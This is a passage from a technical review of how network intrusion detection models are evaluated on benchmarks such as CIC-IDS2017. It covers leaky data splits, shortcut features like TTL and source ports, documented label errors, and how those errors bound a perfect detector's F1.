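Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, show how easily the effect of a second change can be mistaken for an effect of the split. They compared nine models on CIC-IDS2017. Some, including the random forest, processed one flow at a time. Others processed windows of 20 consecutive flows from one conversation (flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol). This second group included an LSTM, which is a neural network that processes a sequence in order, and a transformer, which compares all the items in a sequence with one another. The models sorted traffic into 13 classes, some with very few examples, which is why even the best macro F1 was below 0.8.

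Most conversations have fewer than 20 flows, so about 73% of the windows needed padding. Under the random split, Moczkodan and Ragab followed earlier work and repeated the last flow until the window was full. When they held out whole conversations, they filled the gaps with zeros and masked them so the model would ignore them. They then reran the random split with the masked zeros.

| Model | Random split, last flow repeated | Random split, gaps ignored | Conversations held out, gaps ignored |
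|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.769 | not needed | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.776 | 0.76 | 0.753 |
| Transformer | 0.775 | 0.53 | 0.549 |

The middle column shows that the transformer had come to rely on the repeated flows, and that holding out conversations didn't lower its score any further. Without that column, the results would suggest that it had memorised conversations. Its false positive rate rose from 0.04% to 2.7% between the first and last columns. The random forest uses only the last real flow, so padding doesn't affect it, and its score held up under the stricter split.

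That split separates conversations, but a single campaign can contain thousands of them. A password-guessing tool normally opens each connection from a new source port, so a run of 1,000 attempts is about 1,000 conversations. An 80/20 split would still put about 800 of them in the training set. The forest's stable score is good evidence that it doesn't memorise individual conversations, but it doesn't show how well the forest would detect a new campaign.

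On the second dataset in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, the score depended on which group was held out. Holding out sessions left macro F1 at 0.780, and holding out clients made no difference either, but holding out servers cut the score to 0.588. A stricter split lowers the score only if it separates flows that resemble each other in ways the model uses.

### What time order fixes, and what it leaves

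Many researchers split by time instead, training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic. This needs no campaign labels, prevents a model from learning from traffic recorded after the test period, and shows whether performance declines as traffic changes. In *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025), a traffic classification study, results were at least 3.5% higher with a random split than with training on one week and testing on the following weeks. The difference was smaller in *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026), where a botnet detector's F1 fell from 0.830 to 0.820 with a time-ordered split, although the 0.820 comes from a single training run.

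A split by time can still put parts of the same campaign in both the training and test sets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained on the earliest 70% of each attack family in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the latest 30%. Recall hardly changed for the tree models (99.5% for the random forest and 99.8% for XGBoost) but fell to 96.2% for a neural network. The false positive rate rose from its 1% target to between 1.4% and 1.6%. But the DDoS family is a single run, so the models were trained on the first part of the attack and tested on the rest.

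Splitting by day avoids that but mixes the effect of time passing with the effect of unfamiliar attacks. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained on Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on Friday, when the attacks are mainly DDoS and port scans that the earlier days barely cover. LightGBM's recall fell from 99.8% under random splits to 8.1%, and a random forest's fell from 99.5% to 28.1%. Novelty probably accounts for most of the drop, given how little recall fell when the earlier part of each family stayed in training. Holding out a day of CICDDoS2019 has the same drawback. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), 89% of the attack records on the held-out day belong to families absent from the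 training day.

The test period may also contain too few kinds of traffic to be informative. When Moczkodan and Ragab tested on the last 20% of CIC-IDS2017, that portion contained only two of their 13 classes, and every model scored about the same as one that labels all traffic benign. Even with a better mix of traffic, scores can vary widely with the cut-off date. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) repeated a time-ordered test at eight successive points in its data, and macro F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

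Other leaks do not depend on the order of the flows. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists windows that overlap the boundary between training and test data, scaling computed on the whole dataset, and thresholds set on test data.

Splitting by time also doesn't help if the dataset's publisher has already shuffled the records. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) rejects random splits because neighbouring flows from one capture are near-duplicates, so it splits CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on smart devices, by record order. But *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* describes the CICIoT2023 files as random shards. If so, splitting them by record order, or even holding out whole files, is equivalent to a random split.

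## What do models pick up from testbed traffic besides the attack?

Even if researchers hold out whole campaigns for testing, the training and test data still come from the same test network. If one Linux machine launched every attack, a model can score well by recognising that machine. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that separates the classes only because of how researchers made the recording. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) explains that, for encrypted traffic, a model that relies on shortcuts does well on data from the same source but poorly once conditions change. A stricter split often doesn't help, because the shortcut works equally well in the training and test data.

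### Traces of the machine, the clock and the script

Addresses are the most obvious shortcut, since machines in a test network usually keep fixed roles. In the smart-device data that Roy and Minu used, one machine sent 99.5% of the 680,865 attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (2022), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested ten intrusion datasets and found that the source address alone was often enough to classify the traffic perfectly.

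Most researchers remove addresses before training, but ports can also identify machines. D'hooge and colleagues reached accuracies from 60% to over 90% using source ports alone. The operating system chooses the source port for an outgoing connection from a fixed range. On the lead author's computers, Linux used 32768 to 60999 and Windows used 1025 to 65535. If the attackers in a test network ran Linux and everyone else ran Windows, any flow with source port 20000 would have to be benign.

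A packet's time-to-live (TTL) value is a less obvious trace. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) explains that the sender's operating system sets the TTL to a default, commonly 64 on Linux and Mac or 128 on Windows. Each hop then lowers it by one. A packet from a Linux attacker three hops away arrives with a TTL of 61, and one from a Windows user one hop away arrives with 127. A threshold of 100 separates the two machines regardless of what traffic they send.

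Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) found in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* that TTL and protocol alone separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy. When they changed the protocol in the attack records to UDP and matched the TTL values to those of benign flows, every model they tested classified all the edited records as benign. Models trained on this dataset evidently depend on features that have little to do with the attacks.

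Timestamps are a shortcut because test networks run attacks on a schedule. When Roy and Minu added six timestamps to features describing flow behaviour, LightGBM's macro F1 rose from 92.6% to 99.3%, even with whole captures held out. Each type of attack had its own period in the recording, so a held-out capture fell in the same period as the training captures of that type. A decision tree can split on the period first and then on the flow's behaviour. A linear model has only one weight per timestamp, so it can score earlier or later traffic higher but can't isolate a period in the middle, and its F1 stayed at 90.6%. Adding timestamps lowered a neural network's F1 from 92.6% to 84.1%.

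Flood and colleagues also reran CADE, a published system that recognises traffic unlike its training classes, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The original evaluation had left the timestamp in the data. The table shows F1 on the original dataset and a corrected version.

| Attack treated as new | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
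| Hulk (DoS) | 0.9997 | 0.7614 | 0.9988 | 0.9987 |
| Infiltration | 0.9999 | 0.0537 | 0.9929 | 0.9964 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.8687 | 0.1214 | 0.4968 | 0.0 |

They say performance degrades severely in every setup except the original one, but their figures support this only for password guessing. On the corrected data, CADE detects Hulk and infiltration just as well without the timestamp. For those two attacks, the timestamp seems to have compensated for errors in the original data.

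Attack scripts leave traces too. In CIC-IDS2017, every DoS tool requests a web server's default page, so the server returns almost the same number of bytes each time. About 97% of the response sizes are within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurs in the benign traffic. The size depends on the page, so it would change if an attacker requested a different one.

This lack of variety makes it hard to tell whether a sophisticated detector is any better than a simple one. LUCID, a neural network for DDoS detection, reads ten features from each of a flow's first packets, or 100 numbers for ten packets. Flood and colleagues gave a random forest three numbers per flow: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. Both models had an F1 of 0.997 on the DoS traffic in CIC-IDS2017. Most of the errors were failed connections, and without those the forest scored 1.000. LUCID's extra detail might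 still be useful on more varied traffic.

### How far a single feature goes

A model can learn to treat an unusual destination port as a sign of an attack, because benign scripts in a test network use few services while a port scan tries thousands of ports. On a working network, ordinary programs may use unusual ports too. Researchers often keep the destination port as a feature because it identifies the service under attack, and some attacks only work against one service.

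D'hooge and colleagues balanced several datasets so that half the flows in each were attacks, then trained a small random forest on the destination port alone. It was 91.8% accurate on CIC-IDS2017, 91.7% on CICDDoS2019 and 75.7% on the full UNSW-NB15. On a separate set of DoS attacks against web servers, accuracy was only 71.6%, because benign users were connecting to the same port.

They recommend removing the port from every model and argue that reviewers should send back papers that keep it. But the port alone can't explain scores near 0.997. On CIC-IDS2017, their port model caught 99.1% of attacks but also flagged 15.4% of the leftover benign flows. With attacks at 20% of traffic, as in the full dataset, those rates give an F1 of about 0.76. The experiment shows that the port is a strong shortcut, but not how much any published detector relied on it.

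Removing such features doesn't necessarily make a dataset difficult. In a follow-up study, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, tested 17 security datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malware. They removed duplicates, addresses, ports and timestamps, and for several datasets they also removed other features they had identified as artefacts. Then they fitted the simplest model they could:

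1. For each feature, find the one threshold that best separates attacks from benign traffic in the training data.
2. Discard features whose rule does no better than chance.
3. Average the answers of the remaining rules for each flow.
4. Use the training data to choose an alarm threshold for that average, maximising recall minus the false positive rate.

The table gives results for the averaged rules. An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The merged collection combines several datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity.

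| Data | Area under ROC curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 corrected, DDoS | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| CIC-IDS2017 corrected, DoS | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.823 |
| Merged collection, DDoS | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.865 |
| Merged collection, DoS | 0.905 | 0.820 | 0.811 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.929 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.776 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

For DDoS in the corrected CIC-IDS2017, these figures give an F1 of 0.987. A neural network with an F1 of 0.99 on the same task is therefore barely better than a set of single-threshold rules. On the merged data, the rules' F1 for DDoS is only 0.75, because thresholds that suit one recording don't suit all of them.

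The rules did no better than chance on CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, because few features remained and their values overlapped almost completely between attacks and benign traffic. On UNSW-NB15, the best single rule had an area under the curve of 0.781. Before the team removed the artefacts, two features, including the source TTL, had each exceeded 0.85.

### An audit of seven datasets

Flood and colleagues looked for the causes of such results in the raw traffic of seven datasets, covering more than 65 classes of attack. They grouped the flows in each class by destination port and the number of bytes sent each way, assuming that flows similar in these ways came from the same action. They then picked an example from each group, found its packets in the original capture, and asked six yes-or-no questions about it, each corresponding to a flaw in dataset design. They call these flaws "bad design smells"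 because they are warning signs and don't prove that a result is wrong.

| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor diversity | A tool repeats one action with fixed settings | A basic port scan accounts for 97.8% of malicious flows in one CTU-13 botnet recording |
| Highly dependent features | Features unrelated to an attack identify it | TTL values in UNSW-NB15 |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails, so the victim barely responds | Password guessing against a closed port in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
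| Artificial diversity | Network faults make repeated flows look different | Over 15% of TCP traffic in CIC-IDS2017 is retransmissions, against a usual limit of 3% |
| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic has an attack label | Domain-name lookups in UNSW-NB15's Generic class |
| Wrong labels | The label doesn't match the traffic | Stages of the infiltration attack labelled benign in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |

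The study found questionable design choices in all seven datasets. It also reviewed 38 papers that used the datasets, most of them from leading security conferences, and found little evidence that researchers had examined the raw packets. None of the papers mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. A detector that catches password guessing against a closed port may have learned only to recognise refused connections.

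To check for dependent features automatically, they trained a random forest on one feature at a time and recorded the highest F1 for each attack class. In CIC-IDS2017, nine of the 12 classes large enough to measure reached at least 0.96. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ten of 14 reached at least 0.99. They ran the same test on 12 datasets, mostly real data, from a collection used in general anomaly detection research. Only two exceeded 0.92. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) used a different measure of complexity and again found intrusion benchmarks simpler than even simple benchmarks in other fields.

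A single feature may score highly because it reflects something the attack has to do, so a high score alone doesn't prove an artefact. The Hulk results are stronger evidence of one. When a TCP connection opens, each machine announces how much data it is ready to receive, an amount normally set by its operating system. A forest using only this number from the side that opened the connection identifies Hulk almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but doesn't identify a single Hulk flow in CIC-IDS2017. The feature therefore probably reflects the machines in the 2018 recording.

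### Benign traffic that is too narrow

An attack is easier to separate from benign traffic that is unlike a working network's. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann, 2021) compared the benign parts of UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and the connected-device dataset TON_IoT with a day of traffic from an Australian university and a day from an internet provider. The same program produced the flow records for all five, so differences in flow software can't explain the results.

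They compared nine features, including flow duration, packet size, and the number of source addresses contacting each destination port. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the Wasserstein distance:

W = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

Here U(x) is the share of flows in one dataset with a value of at most x, and V(x) is the same share in the other. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when more flows would have to change value, or change by more, to make the distributions match.

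The university and the provider had very different users, yet their traffic was similar on most features. All three test-network datasets differed much more from both. CIC-IDS2017 was the most similar, and its flow sizes largely overlapped with those in the real traffic.

Some of the difference comes from network size, since a network of 14 machines can't have hundreds of source addresses contacting one port. Size doesn't explain the differences in packet size or in average time per packet. The comparison may even understate the gap, because Layeghy and colleagues used an anomaly detector and network administrators' judgement to remove suspicious traffic from the real recordings, which may also have removed harmless but unusual flows. The distances don't measure how much F1 would fall.

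Benign traffic in the benchmarks varies. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, used clustering algorithms to look for groups within it. One algorithm found three groups in NSL-KDD, four in UNSW-NB15 and six in a sample of CIC-IDS2017. They then trained random forests with these groups as separate benign classes and merged the groups for scoring. F1 stayed at 86.2% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.6% on CIC-IDS2017, and fell from 82.3% to 80.4% on NSL-KDD.

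Giving each group a label may not help because a forest can already learn different rules for different kinds of benign traffic. The algorithm also accepted only groups of at least 10,000 flows, so it couldn't isolate rare activities such as a monthly backup. Wilkinson and Thomson suspect that some of the high score on CIC-IDS2017 comes from features that vary with the time of day, since each attack ran in a fixed time slot. If so, deleting the timestamp wouldn't remove all information about time.

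### Looking inside a trained model

A model trained on a dataset that contains a shortcut may not use it. One way to check is to train a small decision tree to imitate the model. The analyst runs many flows through the model, trains the tree on the model's outputs instead of the true labels, and measures how often the tree and the model agree. If a tree with three or four questions reproduces nearly all the outputs of a large neural network, the analyst can read those questions and judge whether they make sense.

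An analyst has to judge whether a model's rule reflects the attack or the script that ran it. Heartbleed, for example, tricks a server into sending back part of its memory, so a rule based on unusually large replies has some justification. But in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, Flood and colleagues found that all the Heartbleed flows have the same value for total bytes sent by the attacker. A decision tree might well use that value, which depends on how many requests the script sends before closing the connection, and the resulting rule would probably describe the script.

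Another check is to change a feature slightly and see whether the model's prediction changes. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest that detected password guessing against a website in the ISCX 2012 dataset almost perfectly. Its two most important features were the total bytes sent in each direction. The model's F1 fell quickly when they shifted those totals, even though an attacker can add bytes to a request without changing what the attack does.

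Removing a suspicious feature and retraining is less conclusive, because other features may contain the same information. That may be why macro F1 hardly changed when Roy and Minu removed host addresses. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, a model retrained without TTL still had an F1 of only 0.049 on a second dataset and missed 97% of the attacks. The next possible cause was the packet-length features, which can also reflect the equipment or the capture settings.

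### When the attack really is easy to detect

A dataset may be easy because its attacks are easy to detect. A flood of a million identical requests produces uniform traffic on any network, and Flood and colleagues accept that low diversity is reasonable for some attacks of this kind. Roy and Minu's results are the best evidence for this view. They trained LightGBM only on features of flow behaviour and tested it on whole captures held out from training. It detected 99.9% of denial-of-service flows, but only 36% of flows from ARP spoofing, in which an attacker diverts traffic through its own machine. It detected none of the flows from DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through domain-name lookups. It detected 28% of the beaconing flows when the features also included addresses, ports and protocol details.

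Those denial-of-service results show that the signal carries over from one run to another, but not to another network, because the same machine launched the attacks in both the training and test captures. The model also detected 99.97% of SQL injection flows, although SQL injection doesn't depend on volume. It may have detected the repetitive requests of an automated tool.

An attack that is easy to detect as a whole may be hard to detect one flow at a time. A flood does harm through the number of requests, but a detector that classifies each flow separately can't use that number unless its features include counts across flows. In a SYN flood, a single flow still contains a sign of the attack, because the connection never completes. In a flood of ordinary web requests, a single flow may look like a normal visit, so a detector with a near-perfect score may be relying on the page size or traits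 of the attacking machine instead.

### Recording the attack again

The most direct way to tell a real signal from an artefact is to record the attack again with one incidental detail changed, then test the existing model on the new traffic without retraining it. For example, if a detector might be recognising Hulk by the TTL of the Linux machine that ran it, an engineer can run Hulk from a Windows machine with the same target page, network speed and attack settings. If recall falls sharply, the detector was relying on something about the old machine.

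The engineer should also send ordinary web traffic from the original attack machine. If the detector flags it, the machine's identity is enough to trigger an alarm. This second test matters because a detector that flags every unfamiliar machine would pass the first one.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* treats the score on a second dataset as the deciding test for a suspected shortcut. A low score shows that the model fails to transfer, but not why, because the machines, attacks, benign traffic and capture settings all change at once.

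Researchers now have tools for recording traffic under controlled conditions. Flood and colleagues generated DoS traffic with 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth to replace the single setup in CIC-IDS2017. In the most uniform group of flows, 62% of pairs were nearly identical, down from 98% in the original Hulk traffic. This comparison did not measure detector performance.

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) built *ConCap*, a tool that runs an attack in a small isolated network from one configuration file and labels the flows automatically. They recorded 100 repetitions of four activities and 21 variants of two others, and found the flows equivalent, for detection purposes, to those from benchmark datasets and a real smart-home network. Repetitions show how much the traffic varies by chance, but any shortcut that comes from the setup remains in every repetition. Engineers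 need variants that change the machine, the target or the tool's settings to expose such a shortcut.

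## How many benchmark labels are wrong, and what does correcting them do to scores?

A wrong test label changes F1 even when the detector is right. Researchers have looked hardest for such errors in CIC-IDS2017. Several teams have returned to its packet captures to rebuild the flows and labels, and their versions differ from the original and from one another.

### Leftover packets and failed attacks

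The makers of CIC-IDS2017 labelled flows by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack's time slot got that attack's label, whatever it contained. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traces how this rule affected the data.

Some of the errors come from CICFlowMeter, the program that builds the flows. A TCP connection closes when both sides have sent a packet with a FIN flag, which signals that the sender has no more data. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label as the connection they came from. These leftovers make up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain no attack, yet a random forest could tell the leftovers of different attacks apart by details such as header length, which depend on the attack tool. Leftovers could also cause the program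 to swap the source and destination of a later flow. The labelling rule depended on direction, so some attack flows received benign labels.

CIC-IDS2017 also labels failed attacks as attacks. Except for port scans, the attacks in the dataset need an open connection and some data from the attacker. Many flows with attack labels have neither, for instance because a DoS attack had already brought the server down. Engelen and colleagues repaired the flow builder, then relabelled attack flows as "attempted" if they contained no data from the attacker. They counted attempted flows as benign in their experiments. The table shows the effect on a random forest's F1 scores for six classes, under a random 75/25 split.

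| Class | Flows, original | Flows repaired | Attempts removed | F1, original | F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest (DoS) | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hulk (DoS) | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
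| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The weighted average F1 was 0.99 before and after, because the classes that changed most are tiny.

Engelen and colleagues report that they reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traces. Going by their class counts, nearly all of that is reconstruction. Repairing the flows removed about 561,000 records, while only about 9,100 attack flows became attempts, or 2% of the attack flows that remained. (The paper lists 447,362 attempted flows, but that is exactly the drop in the number of benign flows and is probably a slip.)

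The 9,100 labels may not all have been wrong. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that processes one flow at a time can't identify an empty connection as part of an attack. But the botnet flows come from infected machines trying to reach their controller, which refused about two-thirds of the attempts. An operator would want to know about an infected machine even if its connection attempt failed. Flood and colleagues accept that detecting failed attacks is a reasonable goal and ask only that datasets label them as failures.

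The same question applies to Hulk, which is a larger class. The tool is supposed to hold connections open, but the version used here asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Engelen and colleagues doubt that the class can serve its purpose, but they did not change its label, and it makes up 37% of the attack flows in their corrected data.

### Attacks that nobody labelled

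The largest clear labeling error is in the traffic from Thursday afternoon, when the dataset's makers staged an infiltration. A victim downloaded a malicious file, and the attacker then scanned the network for open ports. The original dataset labels 36 flows as infiltration and the scan as benign.

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (*Network Intrusion Detection*, 2022) noticed the pattern while building their own version of the dataset, LYCOS-IDS2017. They couldn't confirm the error, because the original labelling software is proprietary and one of the dataset's creators told them to trust the labels over the website, so they left out all of Thursday afternoon. Lanvin and colleagues (*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, 2022) labelled the scan as an attack. They also found duplicated and out-of-order packets in the captures, which can distort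 features such as packet counts and gaps between packets.

Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, counted the flows in five versions of the data. For Thursday, the version by Engelen and colleagues has 222 attack flows, excluding attempted attacks, while the version by Lanvin and colleagues has 64,407. The two versions contain nearly the same flows. A detector that found exactly the 64,407 attacks would have an F1 of about 0.007 against the Engelen labels, since only 222 of its alarms would count as correct.

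Adding the missed scans to the 9,100 attempts gives about 73,000 questionable labels, or 3% of the repaired flows. That figure excludes Hulk and any errors these teams didn't find. The errors also vary widely by attack type. The relabelling removed 96% of the cross-site scripting flows but none of the DDoS flows.

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has similar faults. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found errors in how the makers of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ran the attacks, computed the features, documented the data and assigned the labels. They rebuilt both datasets and published their labelling code. In their code notes, they tell users to delete one 2018 capture file because it contains the previous day's traffic and so produces duplicate flows. Flood and colleagues also found duplicated benign flows in the 2018 infiltration class.

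### Why corrected data often gives higher scores

Correcting the labels in CIC-IDS2017 has mostly raised scores, the opposite of what we would expect if label errors had inflated them. Rosay and colleagues trained seven models on the original data and on LYCOS-IDS2017, using random splits with equal numbers of benign and attack flows. The table shows four of the models. Linear discriminant analysis and the linear support vector machine both separate classes with flat boundaries, so they can't fit exceptions as trees can.

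| Model | F1, original | F1, LYCOS | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, LYCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 89.2% | 96.7% | 22.1% | 6.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 97.0% | 99.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 99.1% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 99.96% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Label corrections explain only part of the difference. The team also found 34 wrongly calculated features in the published files, including swapped counts of TCP flags. Their program fixes these calculations and drops the leftover packets. In the original data, some of these packets were labelled as attacks while similar ones were labelled benign. With fewer such contradictions, a simple boundary works much better. The forest had little room to improve because it had already fitted the original data, including its faults.

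Corrections can also make a task easier without making the labels more useful. The "attempted" rule depends on whether the attacker sent any data, and the model receives the number of bytes sent as a feature, so a decision tree can reproduce the rule with a single split. This probably explains part of the rise in botnet F1 from 0.60 to 0.99. The forest trained on the original data recognised botnet traffic by the packets that reset refused connections, but on the final data the absence of those packets was an important sign of botnet traffic.

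Pekar and Jozsa found smaller gains than Engelen, Lanvin and their colleagues had reported. Their random forest scored highly on all five versions, with some weaker results on particular days. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as independent, varied much more from version to version. They conclude that a forest can score highly despite faults that a weaker model would reveal. A forest can do this if flows with the same label share some statistical pattern, even one created by an error in the flow builder.

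The forest did worst on Thursday's traffic, where its recall was lower on the original data and on Engelen and colleagues' version than on Lanvin and colleagues' version. But port scans make up 99.7% of Thursday's attacks in that last version, so a detector could miss all the other attacks and still have a recall of 99.7%. Adding a large, easy class to the labels can raise recall without making the rare attacks any easier to detect. The scans don't fully explain the difference, though, because recall was also lower on one of the two versions that Pekar and Jozsa built themselves, which has over 71,000 labelled scans on Thursday.

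The flow builder's rule for ending a flow can shift the class balance enough to change F1 on its own. Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial tools usually end a flow at the first FIN, so the "repaired" flows may look less like those on a working network. From the same packets, they built one version that ends flows at the first FIN and one that does not. Wednesday has about 174,000 attack flows in both, but 329,000 benign flows in one and 691,000 in the other, so attacks make up 35% of flows in the first and 20% in the second.

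Corrections can lower scores too, as they did when Flood and colleagues ran CADE on SSH password guessing in the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *VulValidate* (2026) found a similar pattern in a neighbouring field, the detection of vulnerable code. When it corrected both training and test labels, F1 fell for all five detectors on one dataset and for four of five on another. But when it tested only on corrected labels, training on corrected rather than original labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, which suggests that the corrections improved most of the detectors even though their scores fell.

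Most comparisons of CIC-IDS2017 versions change the training labels, test labels and flows together, so they can't separate the effects of each change. Liu and colleagues wrote separate scripts to measure the effect of the labelling errors alone. The correction matters far more when whole campaigns are held out than under a random split. With campaigns held out, it raised Campos's best F1 by 0.35.

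### What a perfect detector would score

The effect of wrong test labels on F1 is easy to calculate for a detector that makes no mistakes. Let π be the true share of attacks, a the share of attack flows with a benign label, and b the share of benign flows with an attack label. The detector flags exactly the real attacks. Measured against the labels, and as shares of all flows, its results are:

true positives = π(1 − a)

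false positives = πa

false negatives = (1 − π)b

Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives:

F1 = 2π(1 − a) / (π(2 − a) + (1 − π)b)

Suppose 20% of 10,000 flows are attacks, 10% of the attacks are labelled benign and 1% of the benign flows are labelled as attacks. Scored against these labels, a perfect detector would have 1,800 true positives, 200 apparent false alarms and 80 apparent misses, giving an F1 score of 3,600/3,880 = 0.928. If only 1% of flows were attacks, the same labelling error rates would reduce its F1 score to 0.62, because benign flows mislabelled as attacks would be about as numerous as correctly labelled attacks.

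A model can beat 0.928 only by matching some of the wrong labels. It can learn to do this under a random split if the errors come from a labelling rule or a flow builder, because those errors follow a pattern. If the errors were random, it couldn't predict which flows they affect, so 0.928 would in practice be the ceiling. To score 0.99 with no other mistakes, a model would have to reproduce about 87% of each kind of error.

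A model that reproduced every benchmark label, including the wrong ones, would have a measured F1 of 1. Its F1 against the correct labels would be 0.928, because it would miss 200 attacks and raise 80 false alarms. It would still score higher on the benchmark than a detector that made no mistakes.

The Thursday scans allow a rough version of this calculation on real data. Rosay and colleagues count 557,646 flows with attack labels in the original CIC-IDS2017. If the only label errors were about 64,000 scan flows not labelled as attacks, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.946. Campos's random forest got 0.997 under a random split. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that score allows only about 3,350 misses and false alarms in total, so the forest must have classified roughly 95% or more of the Thursday scan flows as benign while flagging nearly all of Friday's 159,000 port-scan flows.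 It seems to have learned to tell the two days' scans apart and treat only Friday's as attacks. The Thursday scan count comes from a version of the dataset with different flow boundaries, so these numbers are approximate, but the gap between 0.946 and 0.997 is too wide for that to matter much.

Errors in the test labels lower the F1 score of a detector that correctly classifies mislabeled traffic, and raise the score of one that has learned the same errors.

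### Auditing a sample of labels

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to look for existing audits before adopting a benchmark and to state which corrected release they used. Even a corrected release needs checking, as the Thursday scans in Engelen and colleagues' version show. Auditors need the packet captures because the flow records may contain the errors they are looking for.

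1. Divide the flows by label and by day, and draw a random sample from each group. A sample of 300 benign flows from Thursday in that version would contain about 53 scan flows, while 300 from the whole week would contain about 11.
2. Find each sampled flow in the packet capture and classify it without looking at its label. Use four answers: attack, failed attack, benign and unclear.
3. Compare the answers with the labels, and weight each group by its size to estimate the error rates.
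4. Calculate the perfect detector's F1 from those rates, once with failed attacks as attacks and once with them as benign.

The formula for the perfect detector also works here if labels and truth are swapped, because F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike. In the swapped version, π is the share of records labelled as attacks, a is the share of attack labels that are wrong, and b is the share of benign labels that are wrong.

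Checking a small sample of labels can't support claims about the third decimal place of F1. If 300 independently sampled benign labels are all correct, the error rate among benign labels could still be as high as 1%. With attacks at 20% of flows, that alone could limit a perfect detector's F1 to 0.98. Showing that a perfect detector could score at least 0.999 would take about 6,000 benign labels with no errors, even if every attack label were correct. Flows from the same campaign also tend to share the same labeling error, so checking thousands of nearly identical flows adds little information.

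A random sample measures the error rate, but a targeted search finds more label errors per hour. The best flows to check first are large groups where a model confidently contradicts the label, provided that it was not trained on that campaign or day. A model trained on Friday's scans and run on Thursday's traffic might flag the unlabelled scan, whereas one trained on a random split has learned to classify it as benign. Benign-labelled flows between an attacker's machine and a victim come second, especially those near the edges of an attack's time slot, where an imprecise timetable or a swapped direction could have caused the error. Attack-labelled flows in which the attacker sent no data come third.

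Automatic checks are less reliable. Flood and colleagues compared each flow with its four nearest neighbours and counted it as suspect if most of them had a different label. This flagged 81% of infiltration flows and 63% of SQL injection flows in CIC-IDS2017, but only 1% of botnet flows, although Engelen and colleagues relabelled two-thirds of that class. The refused connections in that class resemble one another and all had the same label, so the check missed them. Searching for identical flows with different labels also misses errors of this kind. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* deleted exact duplicates from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, then removed only 28 flows for having conflicting labels.

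Inspecting only the disagreements also biases the score. Each time the auditor sides with the model, an apparent mistake becomes a correct answer, while wrong labels that the model has learned stay uncorrected. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of agreements too, and calculate error rates from the random samples alone.

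## What happens when attacks are hidden in the normal training traffic?

Attacks hidden in the traffic used to train a normal-only detector contaminate its training data, and the detector has no labels to identify which records to ignore. In a supervised classifier's training data, the same attacks would be mislabelled as normal, but the classifier usually also has correctly labelled attacks to learn from.

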